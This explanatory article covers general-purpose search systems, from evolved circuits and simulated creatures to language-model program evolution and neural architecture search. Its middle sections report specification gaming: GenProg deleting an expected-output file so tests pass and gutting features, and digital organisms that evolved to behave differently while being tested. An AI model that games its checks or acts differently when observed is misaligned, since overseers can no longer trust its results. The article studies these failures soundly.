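# General-purpose search systems with narrow objectives, from neural architecture search to program evolution with language models

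## What a search system is and where its breadth can lie

A search system is a program that repeatedly proposes solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to propose next. Engineers and researchers use such programs to design electronic circuits, neural networks, mathematical objects and fast code for computer chips. The same program can often work on very different problems. One that looks for better circuits could look for better school timetables if someone wrote a rule for scoring timetables. But each run tries to increase a single score, such as the density of a sphere packing, and produces solutions to only that one problem.

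This makes the systems hard to classify as general or narrow. The classification matters somewhat in practice, because one proposal for building advanced AI safely relies on powerful optimization that stays within a limited task.

### The loop

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with a problem about networks. The aim is to join pairs of 50 points with as many links as possible without any three points forming a triangle or any four forming a closed loop. A simple method starts from a random network, adds or removes one link, and computes a score, which is the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden triangle or loop. It keeps the change if the score went up and undoes it if the score went down, then tries another link, until no single change helps. Researchers call this hill-climbing because it is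 like walking uphill on a landscape where height is the score.

Each network in this example is a candidate, and the search space is the set of all networks the program can propose. The proposal mechanism generates new candidates, here by choosing a link at random. The evaluator scores each candidate and is usually code, but it can be a physical test, such as measuring a real circuit's output. The objective is the quantity that the evaluator computes and the search is designed to raise. Users choose an objective to stand for what they want, the intended goal, but the two do not always match well. Some candidates, called exploits, score high through a flaw in the evaluator without serving the intended goal.

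Hill-climbing stops at the first peak it reaches, which may be a low one. Evolutionary search reduces this risk by keeping a population of many candidates. In each round, the program picks some of the higher-scoring candidates as parents and makes altered copies of them, called mutations. Some programs also combine two parents. The program then scores the new candidates and removes the worst from the population. The vocabulary and logic come from biology, but a large difference is that a person wrote the rule that decides which candidates survive.

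When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called program evolution. Random edits work badly here because most of them break the program. Newer systems therefore use a language model to make the edits, and keep the rest of the evolutionary loop the same. In AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues used, the model receives some of the better-scoring programs from the population and writes modified versions. Fixed code, typically supplied by the user, then runs and scores each new program.

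### Measuring how far a search got

Some searches find a needle and others find something that any guess would have matched. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggested a way to put a number on the difference. Count the candidates that are at least as good as the one the search found, and divide by the size of the search space. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the search has hit. Taking a logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

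$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{candidates scoring at least as well as the one found}}{\text{all candidates in the search space}}\right)$$

Each extra bit halves the target. Twenty bits correspond to roughly one candidate in a million.

As a toy example, let the candidates be strings of 20 binary digits, and let the score be the number of ones. There are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 such strings. A program that draws 1,000 of them at random and keeps the best typically gets a score of about 17. Since 1,351 strings score 17 or more, that result corresponds to $\log_2(1{,}048{,}576/1{,}351)$, or about 9.6 bits.

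If the program now starts from one random string, flips each digit once, and keeps a flip whenever the score rises, every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 stays the same. After 21 evaluations, one for the starting string and one for each flip, the program has the string of twenty 1s. Only one string scores that high, so the result is worth the full 20 bits.

The measure also ignores the number of trials. A program that tries all 1,048,576 strings reaches 20 bits too, and readers of Yudkowsky's posts objected that such a measure will rank exhaustive search first. Yudkowsky had proposed in the same post that judging how intelligent a process is requires dividing its optimization power by the resources it used. By that calculation, the random sampler gets about 0.01 bits per evaluation and the digit-flipper about 0.95. In the discussion under the follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008),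 he added that the measure reflects the size of the target but not how hard the space is to search, because a space that is easy for one method can be impassable for another.

The number of bits also depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky's default is a random draw from the space, whereas *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a more flexible default distribution, which can describe what would have happened without the optimizer. Any working program is extremely improbable if the baseline is random text, but the same program may be worth only a few bits if the baseline is what a competent programmer would write on a first try. People often care about the second baseline. For most real problems, nobody can calculate the number of bits. Yudkowsky conceded this and offered the measure as an ideal that practical measures approximate. The measure also takes the objective as given, so an exploit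 counts for as many bits as a legitimate solution with the same score.

### Why no method searches everything well

Flipping digits worked because each digit contributed to the score separately, so that every step in the right direction showed up as a gain. Suppose instead that one secret string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. A flip now almost always turns a 0 into another 0 and reveals nothing about where to go next. After 21 evaluations the digit-flipper has about one chance in 50,000 of having hit the secret string. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the general figure for searches of this kind. In a space of $|X|$ candidates of which $n$ are optimal, a method that never tries the same candidate twice needs on average

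$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1}$$

evaluations to find an optimal one, if every arrangement of the optimal candidates is equally likely. For one secret string that comes to about 524,289, and no cleverness in the order of trying strings can lower it.

A simple rule can also make hill-climbing counterproductive. Suppose each string scores one point per zero, except the string of twenty ones, which scores 21. From almost any start, every improvement then leads further from the best string.

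Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that this trade-off is universal. Their setting is a finite search space $X$ and a finite set of possible scores. A "problem" is any function $f$ that assigns a score to each candidate, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all such functions. A search method picks each new candidate using only the candidates it has already tried and their scores, and it never repeats one. Write $Y(f,m,a)$ for the sequence of scores that method $a$ collects in its first $m$ evaluations on problem $f$, and let $c$ be any way of turning such a sequence into a performance figure, for example the best score so far. In Igel and Toussaint's notation, the theorem states that for any two methods $a$ and $b$, any $m$, any $c$ and any value $k$,

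$$\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,a))\big) \;=\; \sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

where $\delta$ equals 1 if its two arguments are the same and 0 otherwise. Each side simply counts the problems on which a method achieves performance $k$. The counts always agree. Averaged over all problems, hill-climbing finds high scores no faster than hill-descending does, and neither beats random choice.

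Suppose a method has tried some strings and is about to try a new one. Among all the functions that fit the scores seen so far, equally many give the new string a score of 0, of 1, of 2, and so on. This is true of every untried string, so which one the method picks makes no difference to the score it can expect, averaged over those functions. Repeating the argument at each step gives the theorem.

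How much this matters in practice depends on the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Nearly all of them are patternless noise, and nobody wants to solve a problem drawn evenly from that set. Igel and Toussaint review a sharper version of the theorem, which gives the exact condition under which the result holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems. The set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that if you shuffle which candidate gets which score in any of its problems, the resulting problem is also in the set. All methods then perform equally on the set. If any shuffled version is missing, the equality fails for at least one performance measure.

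Two families of bit-string problems show the difference. In the first, each problem hides a secret string and awards a point only for an exact match. The family has 1,048,576 problems, one for each string. Shuffling a problem's scores among the strings just moves the secret, so all methods tie across the family. The second family also has one problem for each secret string, but the score is the number of positions in which a candidate matches the secret. The digit-flipper solves every problem in this family in 21 evaluations without being told which one it faces. A search method is general only relative to structure that the problems share. In the second family, a small change to a candidate makes a small change to the score.

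Most practical problems have some structure like this. Igel and Toussaint show that the theorem does not apply to a class of problems if the difference in score between neighbouring candidates is capped below the full range of scores. But this guarantees very little (they call it a "free appetizer"), and Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out that the existence of structure does not by itself justify any particular method. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the search.

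*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) examines mathematically whether a general preference for simple problems is enough to make some search methods better than others. It weights each problem by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the problem's scores, so simple problems count for far more than noisy ones. Some methods do beat others under this weighting, but the advantage is small. Under weak assumptions, no computable method does much better than random search. The secret-string problem suggests why. "Score 1 for this string and 0 for the rest" is a short program, so favouring simple problems does not rule it out, and large gains require more specific knowledge than that simple problems are more likely.

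People who run these systems supply some of that knowledge through the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does well on smooth scores that allow hill-climbing and sometimes struggles without them. One of their problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than the obvious score, a count of touching cylinders, which gives no credit for a near miss. Where the structure is already well understood, a specialized method can be the better choice. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers that for linear programming and similar problems, existing algorithms give exact solutions and will probably outperform AlphaEvolve.

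A language model can also bring in knowledge by reading a description of the problem before proposing anything, which the methods in the theorem cannot do. The theorem does not prevent such a system from doing well on a great many problems that people actually pose, but it suggests that the explanation would lie in how well what the model has learned fits those problems.

### Five places where breadth can lie

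A search system can therefore be called "general" in several senses, five of which are useful to separate because a system may be broad in one and very narrow in another.

1. The search procedure may apply to many problems. Hill-climbing needs only a way to alter a candidate and a number to compare. Breadth of this kind costs almost nothing, and the no-free-lunch theorem limits what it is worth.

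2. The proposal mechanism may contain knowledge of many subjects. A random digit flip contains none. A language model trained on a large body of text and code contains a great deal, and can reuse a technique from one field in another.

3. The search space may be large and varied. Twenty-digit strings make a tiny space, while the space of all Python programs includes a solution to every problem that a computer can solve. The same task can often use either sort. Georgiev and colleagues point out that one can look for the 50-point network among networks, or among programs that print networks. Programs cost more to generate, but highly regular networks tend to have short programs, so the switch steers the search towards regular answers.

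4. The objective may cover one case or many. The score for the 50-point network concerns a single network. In other runs Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on a wide range of problem sizes and averaged the results, which favoured programs that had captured a general pattern.

5. The product of the search may itself be able to do many things. A network of 50 points does nothing. A scheduling program does one job. A learning algorithm or a coding agent, found by a search that was just as single-minded, might be useful for thousands.

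A search system and its product can differ in task breadth, the range of different problems that something can handle. A system that can search for almost anything may return an object that does nothing by itself, and a tool with many uses may come from a system built to search for only one kind of thing.

Much of the interest in this distinction comes from *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019). It argued that a collection of AI services could provide the same range of abilities as the single, generally capable agent with its own goals that writers on AI risk had often pictured. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some would develop new services. Drexler cited automated searches for neural-network designs as one example of such development already under way, though he noted that people still had to define the search spaces.

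Drexler's proposal needs powerful optimization to be compatible with a limited task, and he thought the two go together naturally. He argued that strong optimization for a task tends to remove abilities the task does not need, just as optimizing a race car for speed leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. Broad knowledge does not have to widen the task either. A translation system might improve by learning chemistry and history and still only translate text.

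Search systems are an obvious place to check Drexler's argument, since they are strong optimizers with bounded tasks. But the argument has the condition that the objective should be bounded in space, time and scope, and should penalize resource use and effects outside the task. Ordinary evaluators only partly meet this condition. Those that Georgiev and colleagues describe limit each program's running time, but the score measures only how good the resulting construction is.

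## Evolved circuits and simulated creatures

Many evolutionary searches in the 1990s and 2000s made random changes, using no knowledge of electronics, physics or software. Some still produced exploits. Most of the stories circulated only by word of mouth until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) published 32 of them, chosen from 90 submissions. The experimenters had recorded several of the cases themselves before then.

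### A tone detector tied to its chip

A field-programmable gate array is a chip that software can rewire by loading new bits into its memory. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a 10 by 10 corner of such a chip, where each cell can perform simple logic and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits configured these cells, so the search space held $2^{1800}$ candidates. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no parts outside the chip and no clock, which would have made the task easy. Its cells respond in a few nanoseconds, but the waves they had to time were around a hundred thousand times slower.

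The search kept 50 strings. Each generation carried over the best one unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring, favouring higher-ranked parents and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the total output $i_t$ during each burst $t$. The score was the difference between the two tones,

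$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of bursts at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ block an exploit. Without them, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a little credit through a quirk of the measurement, and the search got stuck there. Thompson chose values that gave this useless circuit a score of zero. He had also tried a score that registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those runs failed. The search needed credit for very small improvements.

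The best string in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes were gone. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The finished circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Thompson found this by holding the outputs of cells constant and checking whether performance suffered. A few cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held their outputs constant. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

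Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what the user wanted. The circuit did tell the tones apart, and Thompson had set out to let the search use the chip's physics freely. But an engineer who wanted a design for thousands of devices would see a flaw in the evaluator, which tested every candidate on one patch of one chip. Thompson therefore ran a held-out test, meaning one on a case the search never used for scoring, by moving the circuit to another part of the same chip. The score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

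The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that had occurred during the run, but had brief faults when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, which makes it sound more fragile than it was in these tests. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures and supply voltages.

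### An oscillator that picked up radio waves

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a related experiment that produced a much clearer exploit. Layzell was searching for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave by itself. Each candidate was a way of connecting ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency.

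Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to climb. Layzell therefore gave credit for the strength of the output signal even if the signal was noise:

$$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Big(f_{\text{target}} - \big|f_{\text{target}} - f\big|\Big)$$

Here $a$ and $f$ are the average amplitude and frequency of the output over 20 samples taken in about 2 milliseconds, and $k$ is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady wave. A circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or less scored only $a$, because Layzell did not want to give credit for the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply.

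Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well with a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial. The waves were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn credit for frequency. The score excluded the one outside signal that Layzell had thought of, but it did not require the wave to originate in the circuit.

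Because both experiments tested candidates on real hardware, the searches could use physical effects that nobody had specified. A candidate's bits set the switches, but the measured behaviour also depended on the board, the temperature and nearby equipment. Bird and Layzell report that some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Bird and Layzell also suggest that the tone detector kept time using parasitic capacitance, the small and usually unwanted capacity of a chip's parts to store charge.

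Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance every way in which a circuit and its surroundings can interact. This seems right about radio waves, since a circuit in a simulation without them would have had none to amplify. But programmers also add features to simulations by mistake, and a search can use those too.

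### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, bred populations of several hundred simulated animals made of blocks. The search covered both their bodies and the networks that controlled their joints. For walking, the evaluator placed each creature on simulated ground and computed its average speed over ten seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

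Falling was easier to evolve than walking because it required only height, not limbs and a controller that suit each other. If a stiff rod of height $h$ topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by $h/2$. Each mutation that makes the rod taller therefore raises its average speed a little, so the search can improve it gradually. The remedy was to let each creature collapse and settle before the timing began.

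A corrected score can have a new flaw, as Peter Krcah found when he bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some high scorers were towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times higher. Each of these creatures had a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

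All of these creatures obeyed the simulated physics, but others depended on errors in it. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers from the early 1990s that gained free energy by twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic accumulated. A later simulator for soft robots calculated motion in coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and the creatures evolved to have only a few. Their undersides could then sink into the ground between steps, and the force that corrected this pushed them along. Robert Feldt's 1997 search for a way to brake landing aircraft produced near-perfect scores almost at once. The winning programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

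### Passing a test without doing the task

GenProg, first published in 2009, is an automatic software repair tool. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that GenProg makes random edits that copy, delete or reorder code already in the faulty program, and scores each edited version by the tests it passes. This works more often than one might expect, because most bugs are small and the material for a fix is often elsewhere in the program.

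GenProg sometimes satisfied the tests in other ways. One set of tests compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a file. Weimer (2013) recounts in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that the "repaired" program deleted this file and output nothing, which the comparison counted as a pass. Lehman and colleagues add that every other candidate in the population then received a perfect score too, so the random edit that deleted the file gave its own candidate no advantage.

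Weimer, one of the tool's developers, describes several more cases. Asked to fix a sorting program, GenProg made it always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. A web server had a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which send data to the server. None of the five tests used such a request, and GenProg removed the feature. After the developers added a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Some candidates had effects well outside the task, such as sending developers so many emails that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam. The tests did not penalize any of this, although Drexler's argument for bounded tasks relies on such penalties. Weimer advises people who write tests to check whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes would pass.

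The collection also includes programs that behaved differently when tested. Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves and competed for space, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

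This happened because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. If a faster mutant happened to stop copying when it received those inputs, it passed the test and then outbred its neighbours. The test eliminated other faster mutants at once, so it selected for programs that stopped copying during it. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment, and the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

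### Useful surprises

Some surprising candidates were simply good solutions. When Babak Hodjat tested a new system on a standard logic problem, it produced a program with apparently too few rules to work. His team suspected an exploit, but when they ran the program on every possible input, all the answers were correct. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

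Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers by small corrections, but many of the evolved robots spun their way towards the light instead. Spinning was more robust because it worked at high speeds and tolerated differences between individual robots. Watson and Ficici also found that spinning controllers fill a very large part of the search space, while the textbook design fills a tiny part. Random variation tends to find the more common kinds of solution first, which helps explain useful surprises like this one. It probably also helps explain many exploits, such as falling over instead of walking, because there are more ways to fall over.

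Telling a useful surprise from an exploit requires comparing the candidate with the intended goal, and the answer can differ between users. Le Goues and colleagues describe a GenProg repair that closed a security hole in web software but also disabled one type of text replacement. When they replayed 12,000 recorded requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. The patch was fine as an emergency fix for that website, but for a developer who needed the missing function, it would be no better than removing POST requests.

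### How far the stories can be trusted

These cases are good evidence that a search can exploit an evaluator without intent or a model of the evaluator. In the tone-detector experiment, mutations flipped bits regardless of their function, and the search received only a score for each candidate. An exploit can spread in such a search if random changes can reach it and it scores higher than its rivals. Language models that write candidates may encode a lot of information about how tests work, but the earlier searches found exploits without it.

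One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, but the collection is little help in estimating how often it happens. The organizers asked for anecdotes and picked what they called a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the uneventful runs. The ordinary literature, by contrast, makes exploits look rarer than they are, because researchers usually fix an exploit and publish only the final, successful experiment, as Lehman and colleagues point out. Lehman and colleagues, who are experienced practitioners, think that selecting for something other than what one intended is probably the most common surprise in the field. They suggest a survey to measure how common surprises are.

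In the oscillator experiment, half of the 20 runs reached the intended goal despite a serious flaw in the score. Bird and Layzell do not report how many runs produced radios.

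## Neural architecture search

The architecture of a neural network specifies which operations it applies to its input, in what order, and which layers feed into which. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside those operations, but does not change the architecture. For a long time, experts designed architectures by trial and error. In neural architecture search, a search system designs them instead, and each candidate is an architecture. The evaluator trains a network with that architecture and measures its accuracy on a validation set, a set of examples not used in training. A fair final measure of accuracy uses a third, held-out set of examples, the test set.

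Much of this work used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Even on this dataset, training one network can take hours, whereas the evaluator for the evolved tone detector needed five seconds per circuit. Researchers therefore spent years looking for substitutes for full training that required less computation, and the best known of these led to a serious exploit.

### A controller trained by reward

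In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network to design others. The controller, which proposed the designs, was a small recurrent network. This type of network produces a sequence one item at a time and feeds each output into the next step.

For each layer of a new design, the controller assigned probabilities to the possible values of filter height and filter width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7) and number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64 in the basic version). A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a pattern. The system used the controller's probabilities to draw one value for each choice, and also drew which earlier layers would feed the new one. It then trained the resulting network on 45,000 images for 50 passes and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. The reward was the cube of the best accuracy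 from the last five passes.

The last step was to change the controller's own weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t\mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ choices in a design, $m$ is the number of designs in the batch, $R_k$ is the reward of design $k$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights that would make a choice more likely. All the choices in a design become more likely next time if its reward is above the average, and less likely if it is below. Because every choice in a design gets the same credit, the controller needs many designs to learn which choices are useful.

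The CIFAR-10 run trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. A later paper from the same group gives the duration as 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives it as two weeks. The best design had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best human design in their comparison had an error of 3.46%, though it used a parameter-saving method that they had not adopted. People had also decided to include two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and chosen where to put them.

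Zoph and Le compared the controller with random search on their other task, predicting words in a text collection called the Penn Treebank. The controller found better designs, judged both by the single best design and by the average of the top designs.

### Searching for a cell

A year later, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) made the problem much smaller. Successful human designs tended to repeat a block of layers many times, so the researchers fixed the overall stack by hand and let the controller design only two blocks, or cells. The normal cell keeps the image the same size, and the reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell consists of five steps, and each step takes two earlier outputs, applies an operation to each, and combines the results. The 13 available operations were already common in published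 networks.

The same cell can be used in a network of any depth. Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 with 500 GPUs for four days, then stacked more copies of the winning cells and trained the larger network on ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes. It reached 82.7% accuracy, which was 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design and matched an unpublished one. The cells were therefore useful somewhat beyond the search objective, which measured only accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also improved a system for locating objects in photographs.

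Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* that a controller was unnecessary. They searched nearly the same space with a population of 100 architectures. Each round, their program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, and changed one connection or operation in the copy. It then trained the new network, added it to the population, and removed the oldest member regardless of its accuracy.

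Real and colleagues conjectured that removing the oldest architecture instead of the worst protects the search against luck. Two training runs of the same architecture give slightly different accuracies, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well. If the program always kept its best scorers, a lucky design could keep producing offspring for the whole run. With ageing, an architecture survives only if its copies score well again when the program retrains them. Ageing did help in a toy problem whose only difficulty was a noisy score.

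Real and colleagues ran evolution, the controller and random search five times each. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days. Evolution improved faster than the controller early on, but the two finished about level, and both beat random search. The evolved networks also needed less computation than the controller's, although computation did not count toward the score. Real and colleagues suspect that networks that trained quickly were scored sooner and so had more chances to become parents. The best network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, after they enlarged it to 469 million parameters.

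### DARTS: searching by gradient

These searches took thousands of GPU-days because they trained every candidate separately. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut the search to about four GPU-days by training one large network that contains all the candidates.

Where a cell would normally apply one operation to its input $x$, the DARTS search network applies every operation in the menu $\mathcal{O}$ and mixes the results:

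$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

The fraction turns the numbers $\alpha_o$ into shares that add up to 1. Choosing an architecture now means adjusting these shares, which can change smoothly, so the search can follow a gradient instead of testing one design after another. The problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

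Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error. The inner problem finds the best weights $w$ for a given set of shares, using the training images. The outer problem finds the shares that give the lowest loss on the validation images. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted the shares and weights together on all the images, the resulting designs did worse than designs picked at random, with a final error of 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the procedure.

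Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the network to completion after every small change in the shares. DARTS takes a single training step instead and treats the result as $w^*$. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares and discards the rest, along with all the weights. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, trained the four resulting designs briefly, and chose the best. They then built a larger network from its cells and trained it from scratch, reaching a test error of 2.76%.

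### Random designs do almost as well

Liu and colleagues' random baseline, the best of 24 random designs, had an error of 3.29%. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search a fairer test in the same space, using two methods. The first started training more than 700 random designs and repeatedly kept the top quarter for longer training. The second trained a single shared set of weights, activating a different random design for each batch of images. It then used those weights to rank thousands of random designs and retrained the best one.

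| Method | CIFAR-10 test error | Total search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, NASNet-A | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| Evolution, AmoebaNet-B | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random, best of 24 | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random, early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random, shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |

The first two rows come from different search spaces, so only the last five are directly comparable. DARTS has a small lead among these, but six runs of random search with shared weights ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, a spread larger than the lead. On the Penn Treebank, the best random run slightly beat DARTS and a second run did slightly worse. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers introducing new search methods supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

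In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested how much better searched designs are than random ones. For each of eight methods and five image datasets, they drew eight random designs from the method's own search space, ran the search eight times, and trained all the designs the same way. On CIFAR-10, search changed accuracy by −0.48% to +0.74%, depending on the method, relative to the average of the random designs. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs were worse than the random ones.

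They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. DARTS's published result corresponds to 97.24%. If the random accuracies follow a bell curve, about 18% of random designs do at least that well, so the search achieved roughly 2.5 bits of optimization power relative to its own space. This estimate is rough because different laboratories trained the networks. The average random design also beat the best of Liu and colleagues' 24 random designs, which suggests that their baseline was weak.

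Yang and colleagues found that a set of standard training tricks raised the accuracy of random designs by over three points, while replacing the menu of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. They conclude that the hand-designed structure of the cells and the training recipe account for most of the quality.

The searches still had some value. At an error rate of 3%, a gain of 0.3 percentage points removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes, and Real and colleagues' controlled comparison did find an advantage over random search. But people had excluded nearly all the bad architectures before any search began. AutoML-Zero later tried to remove this help by searching over basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers.

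### How DARTS collapses

DARTS often produced cells made almost entirely of skip connections, one of the operations it can choose from. A skip connection passes its input on unchanged. It is useful alongside other operations, but it has no weights, so a cell with little else can learn very little.

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) reproduced the problem by giving DARTS fewer operations to choose from, which should have made the search easier. When the only options were a skip connection and one type of convolution (a layer of filters), DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. In another test, the options were the convolution and an operation that replaced its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in the normal cell, and the average test error was 6.95%, compared with about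 2.9% with the full set of operations.

A third test used a space of 81 architectures, all of which Zela and colleagues had already trained and tested. DARTS came close to the best one, but after about 40 passes through the data its choice got worse. The validation error of the search network still settled at a low level, so the objective did not show that the search was moving away from the intended goal.

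DARTS optimized the performance of a mixture, but the goal was a good single design. It scored the mixture during the search and then derived a design from the shares, assuming that a large share meant a useful operation. It never scored the collapsed design during the search. This differs slightly from the case of the creatures that fell over instead of walking, because the evaluator measured those creatures directly.

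*Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) explains why that assumption fails. In some networks, successive layers all refine an estimate of the same thing, so swapping two layers does limited damage. The DARTS search network behaves this way. Swapping connections within each cell lowered its accuracy only from 88% to 81%, whereas a similar test on a conventional layered network lowered accuracy from 93% to 10%. At each connection, the skip operation therefore passes on the current estimate, which already combines the results of many operations, while the convolution supplies a new estimate from one operation, which is usually less accurate.

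The best mixture of two estimates gives more weight to the more accurate one. If the convolution's output has four times the error variance of its input, and the errors are independent, the best shares are 80% for the skip connection, which copies the input, and 20% for the convolution. Mixing in the convolution improves the estimate, but DARTS keeps the operation with the larger share, here the skip connection, which improves nothing by itself. As training goes on, the input becomes a better estimate and the skip connection's share grows. When the only choices were a skip connection and a convolution, the skip connection had the larger share on 12 of 14 connections, although the convolution was the better choice on half of them.

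Skip connections have another advantage during the search, because they make deep networks easier to train. Consistent with this, the cells in *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) contained more skip connections when the search network was deeper, up to 16 of 16 operations.

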